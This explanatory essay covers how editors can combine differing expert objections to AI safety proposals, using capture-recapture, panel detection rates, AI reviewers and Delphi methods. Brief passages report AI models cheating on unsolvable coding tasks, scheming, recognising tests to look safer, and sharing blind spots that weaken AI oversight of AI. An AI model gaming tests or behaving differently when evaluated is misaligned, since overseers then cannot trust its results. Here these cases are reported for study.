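# Combining experts' differing objections to new AI safety proposals

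## What reviewers of a safety proposal disagree about

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A *safety proposal* is a plan, method or argument meant to make an AI system safe or to show that it is safe. Examples include training methods, monitoring schemes and tests. An *objection* is a stated reason why a proposal, or one claim in it, may fail. After looking for objections, whether or not they find any, reviewers each give a *verdict*: accept, reject, a score, or a probability that the proposal will work.

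Experts who review the same safety proposal usually raise different objections and often reach conflicting verdicts. An editor, a funder, or a company that wants to release a model then has to turn the reviews into one decision. Counting the verdicts discards the reasons behind them. Counting the objections doesn't work well either, because one objection can outweigh all the others. A *fatal objection* is one that, if true, defeats the proposal however good the rest of it is. A reviewer can be quite sure that an objection would defeat the proposal but unsure whether the objection is true.

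### A proposal and its five reviewers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan in which AI models take over a growing share of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Nobody can take the resulting research reports on trust. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the company Anthropic, tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that had no solution. So suppose someone proposes that a second AI model should check the first model's research reports before people rely on them. The proposal needs three claims:

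- (A) The checker catches serious faults.
- (B) The checker's mistakes are independent of the first model's mistakes.
- (C) The cost is bearable.

Five people review it.

| Reviewer | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | Verdict on the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rejects | accepts | accepts | reject |
| 2 | accepts | rejects | accepts | reject |
| 3 | accepts | accepts | rejects | reject |
| 4 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accept |
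| 5 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accept |

Four of the five accept each claim, yet three of the five reject the proposal.

Each of the three critics has a respectable case. Reviewer 1 can point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss, and that some AI mistakes look nothing like human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research model that writes a test for hidden disloyalty and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell that it is being tested. A checker that learned from human errors might miss that mistake. If a proposal promises checking that takes little effort, Reviewer 3 can reply that a skilled person still has to resolve every alarm, and that AI models write reports faster than people read them.

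To assess Claim B, suppose the first model puts a serious fault in 10% of its reports, and the checker missed 5% of the faults that researchers planted in a trial. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the first model's mistakes, then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so one report in 200 carries an unnoticed serious fault. But if the two models share blind spots, and the checker misses half of the serious faults the first model really makes, then 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one report in 20. In that case the trial's 5% is correct for planted faults but far too low for real ones.

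A good deal of evidence supports Reviewer 2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure of similarity. Switching to another kind of checker may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheaper and faster type of AI judge made nearly all of its confident errors where ordinary language models also made errors. Such a judge would ease Reviewer 3's worry about cost but not Reviewer 2's worry about shared errors.

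Claim B, as worded, looks hard to defend, although the evidence against it comes from multiple-choice questions and grading tasks, which are quite different from research reports. The proposer could make a weaker claim, that the two models' mistakes overlap little enough for the checker to be worth having. The same evidence would not rule out this weaker claim, which depends on how much the mistakes overlap.

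### What an objection attacks

The target of an objection determines how a proposer can reply. Argumentation theory, the formal study of how arguments support and defeat one another, has names for some of these targets. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), a critic can *undermine* an argument by contradicting a premise, *undercut* it by attacking the step from premises to conclusion, or *rebut* it by arguing for the opposite conclusion. Reviewer 2 undermines the proposal's argument by denying the premise of independence.

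An undercutting critic accepts a premise but denies that it supports the conclusion. *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) describes such a premise as one that "is a correct statement" but whose use in the argument is invalid. In a case from Bowkis and colleagues that fits this description, ten research papers each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rest on one unproven assumption about how models behave, together they are worth much less than ten independent papers, even though no single paper contains a mistake. A checker could judge every paper correctly and the research as a whole could still mislead. A, B and C might all be true in this case, and a better checker would not fix the problem.

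Objecting to the evidence for a premise is more modest than objecting to the premise itself. Reviewer 1 thinks the checker does not catch serious faults. A more cautious colleague might say only that a trial with planted faults does not show that the checker catches serious ones. The proposer can answer the colleague with a better trial, but if Reviewer 1 is right, the proposer needs a better checker.

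A reviewer can accept a proposal's whole argument and still object to its *cost* or *scope*. A reviewer who objects to scope agrees that the proposal works in some cases but denies that it works where it needs to. Nate Soares, who has written critical surveys of alignment research, raises this objection to much of the field. He expects alignment to break when a system's abilities suddenly begin to generalise, and thinks current research proposals neglect that problem.

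How an objection is classified depends partly on how much the proposer wrote down. In the example, claim C is that the cost is bearable, so Reviewer 3 is disputing a premise. If the proposer had never mentioned money, the same objection would be just as serious, but it wouldn't contradict anything in the proposal.

Two objections can be compatible, redundant or contradictory. "The models share blind spots" and "the checking costs too much" can both be true. "Both models learned from the same data" and "both models fall for the same false proofs" are nearly redundant, and an editor who counts them as two faults has probably counted the failure of claim B twice. "The planted faults were as hard to find as real ones" and "the planted faults were easy" contradict each other, so at most one is right. Some pairs only look contradictory, since a checker can both miss too many serious faults and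 raise too many alarms.

Outright contradiction between reviewers seems fairly uncommon. In *When Reviewers Lock Horn*, Kumar, Ghosal and Ekbal (2023) counted two passages as contradictory if a reader would think it very unlikely that both were true. Two experienced researchers applied this test to 1,500 pairs of reviews of machine-learning conference papers and found a contradiction in 227 pairs, about 15%. They counted only explicit contradictions and did not consult the papers under review, so the true share is probably higher. Contradictions also vary in strength. In *When Reviews Disagree*, Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) grade them from 1 to 3, with 0 for a pair that turns out not to conflict.

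In the example, the three objections are compatible, but each critic disagrees with the four people who accept the claim that the critic rejects. This disagreement is often hard to see in real reviews, because a reviewer who doesn't mention independence may have checked it and been satisfied, or may never have considered it.

Reviewers can also disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that some disagreement is appropriate, and that this is overlooked by researchers who apply psychological measurement to peer review, who tend to treat low agreement as a defect. Reviewers 3 and 4, for example, might agree on exactly what the checker costs but disagree about how much safety is worth.

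### Why nobody can simply try it and see

Most of these disagreements would matter less if someone could run the proposal and see what happened. But a new safety proposal has no track record, and that test often can't be run. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes alignment as a problem of evidence of absence, because researchers have to justify great confidence that something will not happen and cannot ethically test to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe.

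Bowkis and colleagues compare this with ordinary science, where repeated testing corrects bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but an over-optimistic judgement that a model is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately made to misbehave, and then have to judge how far the results apply to what they care about.

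Much of the disagreement is about how far results from current models carry over to later ones. A more capable model has more ways to go wrong and to avoid notice. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* combines a quite positive view of current models with serious worry about future ones, so reviewers on either side could cite it. A model that recognises a test may also look safer than it is, as an experiment described in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) suggests. Researchers trained models further on texts about evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

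Mathematical proof can only partly resolve these disagreements. The same work covers a result that checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is undecidable for the most general kinds of architecture, meaning that no procedure can always return the right answer. For simpler feed-forward networks the task is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. These results don't rule out proofs about restricted systems or narrow properties, but they make it unlikely that reviewers will ever have one general procedure to settle their disputes.

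Independent checks could fill some of the gap, but they seem scarce. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, since one person coded only ten papers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to 28%, though even that would be low for a field in which errors can have such serious consequences.

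That leaves expert opinion, and experts disagree about which approaches are worth pursuing and which have worked. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of safety research from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million would buy. The nine who rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents largely agreed, with a variance (a measure of spread) of about 0.5 on both questions. The twelve who rated work on verifiable and robust AI architectures disagreed much more, with variances of 2.6 and 3.0. An even split between 1 and 5 gives a variance of about 4, so some of them must have rated the area near the top of the scale and others near the bottom. The groups were small, and respondents chose which areas to rate.

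Experts also differ about past results. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise AI, have worked better than he expected. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress on training models to do research tasks that people cannot reliably judge. Both may be right, since they are discussing slightly different tasks.

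Reviewers sometimes disagree because an expert in AI may know little about the particular argument under review. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

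### Three readings of "everyone is half right"

A common rule of thumb, the *half-right heuristic*, is that when informed people disagree, each probably has part of the truth. John Stuart Mill gave it a classic statement in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that sometimes the received opinion is false and a rival opinion true, and sometimes the reverse, but more commonly the conflicting doctrines "share the truth between them". He was writing about subjects that the senses cannot settle, and most safety proposals roughly fit that description.

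"Part of the truth" can mean several things, which lead to different decisions. Testing any of them requires disputes whose answers later became known. Few disputes about safety proposals have such answers, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as peer review and forecasting. Each meaning has to be tested against the possibility that one person was right and the rest were wrong.

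On the *truth-in-between reading*, the right answer lies between the reviewers' estimates. For example, two travellers might guess that a suitcase weighs 18 and 26 kilograms when it weighs 22. This reading is more plausible if right answers usually fall within the range of the estimates and a compromise figure is usually closer than a single estimate. Answers outside the range count against it, because they mean everyone erred in the same direction. The reading applies to quantities, such as the probability that the checker will work, but not to the choice of whether to release a model, which has no halfway point.

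It also helps if people form their estimates separately. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example. Adam puts the probability of something at 0.8 and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. Beatrice then moves to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, who keeps his estimate. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, averages it with their current ones and gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. The three original estimates average about 0.53, and Charlie's result is higher because he has counted Adam one and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice's revised estimate.

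On the *separate-faults reading*, each reviewer has found a different real fault. Suppose two friends look over a used car, and one finds rust under the doors while the other hears the gearbox grind. The buyer should add these faults together rather than average them, and may well reject a car that each friend alone thought tolerable. Mill's own example is closer to this than to a compromise. He thought the eighteenth century's admirers of civilisation were nearer the truth than Rousseau, their great critic, but that Rousseau saw truths they missed.

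If Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 have each found a real fault in the checker proposal, it is worse than any of the five believed, and Reviewers 4 and 5 are wrong about all three claims. This reading gains support if later investigation confirms most of the reported faults and finds few duplicates. It loses support if many of the faults turn out to be imaginary or the same fault in different words. Little overlap between the lists is not enough by itself, since lists of faults made up at random would also overlap very little.

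On the *different-conditions reading*, each reviewer is right under different conditions. Two colleagues might disagree about whether cycling to the office is faster than driving because one travels at rush hour and the other at six in the morning. Similarly, Reviewer 1 might be thinking of the models of two years from now, and Reviewer 4 of the ones in use today. The reading is supported if the disagreement disappears once the reviewers answer separately for each condition, and later results show that each was right under the condition they had in mind. If they still disagree about the same model, the same reports and the same budget, the reading fails for that dispute. It is also too easy to apply after the result is known, because anyone who looks hard enough can find some condition under which a mistaken reviewer would have been right. A fair test therefore requires the reviewers to name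 their conditions before they see the result.

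## Combining the lists of faults that reviewers find

If the separate-faults reading is right, an editor should merge the reviewers' lists, remove duplicates and mistakes, and treat the rest as the proposal's known faults. The completeness of the merged list depends on how many faults each reviewer misses and whether reviewers miss the same ones. Both are hard to measure on ordinary papers because nobody knows how many faults those papers contain. Researchers in medical publishing avoided this problem by planting faults in papers themselves.

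### How much one reviewer catches

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and some did not, and some were asked to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the names nor asking for signatures made a detectable difference to that number.

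*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers in turn, and each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups of reviewers received training after the first paper, but the training helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that appraises medical research, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may help reviewers detect slightly more errors.

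On average, a reviewer therefore caught between a quarter and a third of the planted faults. The average doesn't measure how much the reviewers' lists overlapped. If everybody had noticed the same three errors, a second reviewer would have added nothing. The lists seem to have overlapped partly, because some errors were much easier to spot than others. In all three papers the reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial allocates patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper.

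Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had had the same chance of catching each error, independently of the others, it would have been about 1.4 at most. Reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors, which is a reason to be careful with Reviewers 4 and 5, who found nothing wrong with the checker proposal. They may be right, but reviewers who had missed its faults would have given the same verdict.

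These experiments counted how many planted errors the reviewers caught, but not how many of their other complaints were unfounded. Also, people who review medical trials know fairly well what a sound trial looks like, while reviewers of a new kind of safety proposal have less to compare it with and could easily do worse.

### What each further reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of noticing any given fault, and that one reviewer's success does not affect another's. One reviewer misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of faults that at least one of them finds is then, on average:

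1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to 13 datasets of faults in user interfaces. Some datasets came from ordinary users trying out a system, and others from evaluators inspecting it. The formula fitted well, with an average *p* of 0.31, close to the rate in the medical experiments.

The values behind this average range widely, from 0.12 to 0.58, and depended heavily on who the evaluators were. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. People with no special training found 22% of its known problems each, usability specialists found 41%, and specialists who were also experts in that kind of interface found 60%. By the formula, three untrained evaluators together would find about half the problems, fewer than one expert of the last kind found alone.

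The table below uses *p* = 0.3. The middle column assumes that all faults are equally visible. The right-hand column assumes that half the faults are easy, with a 55% chance that a given reviewer notices each one, and half are hard, with a 5% chance, so the average is still 30%.

| Reviewers | Share found, all faults equally visible | Share found, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
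| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Even in the middle column, each reviewer adds less than the one before, because more of what they notice is already on the list. In the right-hand column, the total levels off much sooner. The first five reviewers find nearly all the easy faults, and the next five mostly find them again. One user test in Nielsen and Landauer's collection shows how many hard faults there can be. Fifteen people tried out a set of office programs and ran into 145 problems. Only one person ran into each of 76 of these, so a sixteenth person would very likely have run into new ones.

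Shared training has a similar effect. Some faults, such as a slip deep inside a long proof, are hard for anyone to see, while others are hard only for the people on a particular panel. Five machine-learning researchers might all overlook a statistical flaw in the trial of the checker that a statistician would notice within minutes. For that fault, *p* is close to zero for all five and would be for a sixth machine-learning researcher too, so the panel needs a statistician instead.

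The formula also treats every fault as equally important. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* re-examined some usability data and found that the formula held for simple counts of problems, but that these counts could mislead badly once severity and frequency were taken into account. This matters for a safety proposal because a panel that has found 83% of the faults may still have missed the fatal one.

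### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The overlap between two lists gives some idea of what both reviewers missed. Biologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some animals, mark them, let them go, and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch carry marks, the first batch must have been a large part of the population. In a review, the first reviewer "marks" faults by listing them, and the second "recaptures" some of them. If the first finds *n*₁ faults, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

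*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the editor asks Reviewers 1 and 2 for every fault they can find in the full plan for the checker, including small ones. Reviewer 1 lists 8 and Reviewer 2 lists 6, with 3 in common. Reviewer 2 found 3 of Reviewer 1's 8 faults, or three eighths. If Reviewer 2 found the same fraction of all the faults, then 6 is three eighths of the total, and the total is 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. Together they listed 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 different faults, so about 5 remain to be found.

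With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on the editor's judgement about what counts as the same fault. If one of the three matches turns out to be two different faults described in similar words, the estimated total rises to 8 × 6 / 2 = 24. The reviewers have found 12 of these, so the number remaining rises from 5 to 12. Imaginary faults also distort the estimate. If 2 of Reviewer 1's faults and 1 of Reviewer 2's are mistakes that the other reviewer didn't share, the correct figure is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, with 8 found and only 2 remaining. Someone therefore has to check the lists for false matches and imaginary faults before calculating the estimate.

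Shared blind spots lower the estimate. Take a plan with 20 faults, ten easy and ten hard, with the same chances of detection as in the table. Each reviewer will find about 6, and about 3 will appear on both lists, nearly always easy ones. The formula gives 6 × 6 / 3 = 12. The two reviewers have found 9 between them, so by this estimate 3 faults remain, when the actual number is 11. Faults that neither reviewer could have noticed don't affect the calculation.

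The estimate will instead be too high if Reviewer 1 reads mainly the technical sections and Reviewer 3 mainly the budget, because their lists will hardly overlap however thorough they are. When the lists don't overlap at all, *m* is zero and the formula gives no answer. This is the case for the three original objections to the checker proposal, since each critic attacks a different claim. The lack of overlap is still a sign that the search may be far from complete.

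Software engineers have tested the method more than anyone else who reviews documents. They began using it in 1992 to decide whether a document needed another inspection, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues' *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method's assumptions do not fully hold in software inspections and that it underestimates the remaining faults, as the example above would suggest. They proposed correcting the estimates with a factor based on past experience.

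The most thorough test is probably *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). It used records of eight inspections of requirements documents, each with six to eight inspectors and between 15 and 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more inspectors from these records and compared hundreds of estimates with the true number of defects. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use by their standard, which allowed a typical error of up to 20% and ruled out versions prone to extreme estimates. Some versions occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, including one from a team of three that was fifteen times the true number.

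Briand and colleagues recommended a version called the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For three inspectors its typical estimate was still 27% too low, though it did better with four or five. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most other evaluations also favoured it, but that after ten years of research the field still needed experience of using the method in practice.

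A panel of five is therefore just large enough for a rough estimate, provided that all five have searched the whole proposal. An editor would be wise to treat the result as a minimum. The editor could also ask the reviewers how much they think they have missed, which takes less work. Briand and colleagues mention an earlier study in which inspectors guessed how many of the defects they had caught, and on the whole their guesses were neither too high nor too low. Some people may still find such guesses too subjective a basis for a decision.

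### Why the lists come before the discussion

Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, which is a drawback of putting the reviewers in a room to compile one list together. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this tendency with a *hidden profile*, a choice in which the best option is apparent only to someone who combines facts that different members hold.

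In a small version, three people choose between Candidate A, who has four good points, and Candidate B, who has three. All three people know all of B's points and the same one of A's, and each also knows a different one of A's remaining three. Each person therefore knows two points for A and three for B and arrives preferring B, although the group together knows enough to prefer A. In the experiments, groups whose members all had full information chose the better candidate 83% of the time. Groups with divided information usually failed to, because they spent their time discussing facts they had in common and facts that supported their initial preferences.

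In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave half of the information to every member and divided the other half among the three. The groups spent more of their discussion on the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

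Later work supports a weaker version of the finding. Across 20 publications, groups discussed shared information more than unshared information, but the difference was smaller than researchers had expected, and it shrank when there were few options or the discussion was short. Groups also fail because people give more weight to new facts that fit the choice they have already made. By one estimate, this habit alone would make nearly half of groups fail, even if every relevant fact came up.

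A review panel can easily fall into the same pattern. All five reviewers have read that the checker missed only 5% of planted faults, while perhaps only Reviewer 2 knows how often language models make the same mistakes. In a meeting, the reviewers will bring up the 5% figure repeatedly and may mention the shared mistakes once, if at all. A written list at least gets Reviewer 2's point to the editor. It also makes sense to ask for the list before the verdict, since a reviewer who has already decided to accept will probably take the next objection less seriously.

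Capture-recapture also requires separate lists. Once Reviewers 1 and 2 have compared notes, both can list all 11 faults, and the formula gives 11 × 11 / 11 = 11, even if there are more faults to find.

### Adding AI reviewers to the panel

The planted-error experiments could not show whether reviewers' objections are mostly real. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate objections to 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some objections came from the papers' original reviewers, and the rest came from three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models had access to each paper's supplementary files and code and could raise up to five objections each. Stronger models have come out since.

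An objection counted as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. By that standard, 92% of the objections from each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with 82% to 86% of those from the AI reviewers and 79% of those from the paper's worst human reviewer. A stricter test also required the objection to be significant and to come with enough evidence. About 48% of the best human reviewer's objections passed, compared with 36% for the worst human reviewer and 50% to 60% for the AI reviewers.

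These results suggest that most objections are correct but that perhaps half don't matter much. The judgements are somewhat unreliable. When two scientists rated the same objection, they agreed about its correctness 86% of the time, but because they called most objections correct, they would often have agreed by chance. One common correction for chance puts their agreement at only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while another, meant for lopsided ratings like these, puts it at 0.82.

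Only about 26% of one human reviewer's objections had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper. Under the assumptions of capture-recapture, that share also estimates the proportion of all possible objections that the second reviewer found. It is close to the detection rates in the planted-error experiments, though the match may be partly luck because the reviews included trivial and mistaken points. Together with the high rate of correct objections, the match is still good evidence for the separate-faults reading, at least for scientific papers.

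The AI reviewers' objections overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did. Kim and colleagues paired every objection in one review with every objection in another and used a language model to judge which pairs made the same criticism of the same thing. About 3% of pairs matched when both reviewers were human, about 5% when one was human and the other an AI, and about 21% when both were AIs.

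The capture-recapture estimate is 1 divided by the share of pairs that match. In the earlier example, 3 of the 8 × 6 = 48 possible pairs matched, and 48 / 3 = 16. Applied roughly to these averages, the method gives about 30 possible objections to a typical paper based on the overlap between two people, but about five based on the overlap between two AI reviewers. An editor who used two AI models to judge whether a search for objections was complete would stop far too early.

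Some of that overlap may come from the limit of five objections, since each model would pick the most prominent problems. In a later test that relied on an AI judge, GPT-5.4 made 27% of the human reviewers' best objections when limited to five and 42% when limited to 15, with no loss of quality. Even so, the similarity is consistent with other researchers' finding that language models share wrong answers on multiple-choice questions.

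A single AI reviewer matched about 27% of a human reviewer's objections, slightly more than another human did, with a list half as long. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' objections had no counterpart in any human review of the paper, and 82% of those were correct, though they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. If three models each find 27% of the human objections independently, the detection formula predicts that they will find 61% together, but they found only 46%. The gap could be explained by blind spots the models share, or by a large number of human objections that are hard for any other reviewer to think of.

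The scientists' comments suggest that the models had some habits in common. The models often asked for things that a field doesn't expect. One asked for details to be added to a particle physics paper that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep within the collaboration. Another complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper contained an equation for doing so. But the models also read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do.

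For the checker proposal, one AI reviewer would be a useful sixth member of the panel, particularly if it went through the code and data from the trial. Someone who knows the field would have to check its objections. A second and third model would cost little and may find a few more faults. But their agreement with the first is weak evidence that an objection is right, and even weaker evidence that the proposal has no other faults.

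## Delphi panels: anonymous rounds of judging and revising

Even with a complete list of objections, an editor still has to work out which ones are right. In the checker example, Reviewers 4 and 5 have never had to answer Reviewer 2's evidence that language models make the same mistakes, and Reviewer 2 doesn't know why they found the trial convincing. When groups meet, they tend to dwell on what everyone already knows, and a senior or talkative member can sway the rest. A *Delphi panel* lets experts respond to one another without meeting. They judge anonymously, see a summary of the others' judgements and reasons, and revise over several rounds.

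Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial that aimed at "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. At first, the highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest. After several questionnaires, it was only two or three times the lowest, though nobody has ever found out whose estimate was closest.

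*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Members don't learn who gave which answer, an organiser controls what they see between rounds, and the group's answer is a statistic, such as a median, rather than a statement everyone has signed.

### From first answers to a group answer

The organiser chooses the experts, ideally people who know different things, and writes a question more specific than "Will the checker work?" Suppose the editor asks the five reviewers what percentage of the serious faults in the first model's real reports the checker will miss. Each reviewer writes down a number and the reasons for it without seeing the others' answers.

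The editor then sends everyone an unsigned summary with the median (the middle answer), the spread, and the main arguments for higher and lower figures. The reviewers reconsider and answer again. A panel can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers stop changing, or when they are close enough together. Some designs require full agreement. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three language models discuss questions such as whether a paper deserves acceptance, and the discussion ends only when all three give the same value. A fixed number of rounds is probably safer with people, who may agree just to be finished. The final answer is usually the median or mean of the last round.

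The table shows the reviewers' first answers and two ways the second round might go.

| Reviewer | First answer | Second answer, if the reasons persuade people | Second answer, if people drift towards the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Median | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Highest minus lowest | 45 points | 20 points | 15 points |

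The answers move much closer together in both cases. If the checker misses half of the serious faults, persuasion has brought the median most of the way to the truth, whereas drift has left the median where it was and the two reviewers who were nearly right have abandoned their answers. Someone who saw only that the answers had converged could not tell which had happened. Dalkey reported pronounced convergence in most cases, so convergence alone is weak evidence that a panel has learned anything.

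One of RAND's rules could encourage drift. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend or reconsider it. Here that range runs from 5% to 40%, so only Reviewer 2 has to justify an answer, even though Reviewers 4 and 5 may be furthest from the truth. The rule brings out Reviewer 2's evidence, but a busy person might find it easier to write "40%" next time. An editor can avoid this by asking everyone for reasons.

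### Talking between rounds, or mapping the disagreement

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the members talk to each other. They look into the question and answer privately, discuss their answers with a facilitator's help, and then answer privately again. The organiser combines the second set of answers. The members don't have to agree by the end of the discussion. Talking lets them share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, but makes their answers less anonymous.

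*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this protocol to estimate how much language models add to particular risks. Because the experts may have little practice with probabilities, they do simple calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. A risk model can contain tens of quantities, and the experts estimate each one for five levels of AI capability. With 30 quantities, each expert makes 150 estimates per round, so they work at their own pace instead of meeting for a day.

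A *policy Delphi* aims to find out what people disagree about and why, rather than to reach consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. Its 29 participants were mostly policymakers, academics and staff of think tanks and other non-profit groups; 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. The organisers let new people join halfway through, and the second round asked about specific policies instead of repeating the first round's questions. This brought in more views, but since nobody revised an answer, the study can't show whether feedback changes minds.

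Ojanen and colleagues asked separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. For example, 86% of respondents thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Asked whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, 58% were in favour, 21% were against and the rest were neutral. Written comments showed that people who gave similar ratings for the size of AI's risks were worried about different things, some about harms to society in the next few years and others about long-term threats to human survival.

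Ojanen and colleagues' definition of "high" consensus seems generous. It requires 80% or more of panellists to choose one of two neighbouring answers. By that rule there was high consensus that governments were "neutral to unlikely" to restrict large models severely for safety reasons, but half of the people counted in that consensus had chosen the neutral answer.

Asking about cost and worth separately would help the checker too. If Reviewers 3 and 4 differ only about worth, another round of evidence is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

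### Whether revising makes the answers more accurate

To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. In experiments reported in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), students answered general-knowledge questions. Anonymous feedback improved the group's answer more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two, and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one, and about the same in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group. These counts favour Delphi, but they don't show how large the improvements were, and many of the experiments used students and simplified versions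 of the method.

RAND also published a much harsher assessment. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi by the standards of social experiments and called it "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". Most of the experiments in Rowe and Wright's review came later and answer part of this criticism, but they don't show that a panel will be accurate on questions whose answers nobody can check.

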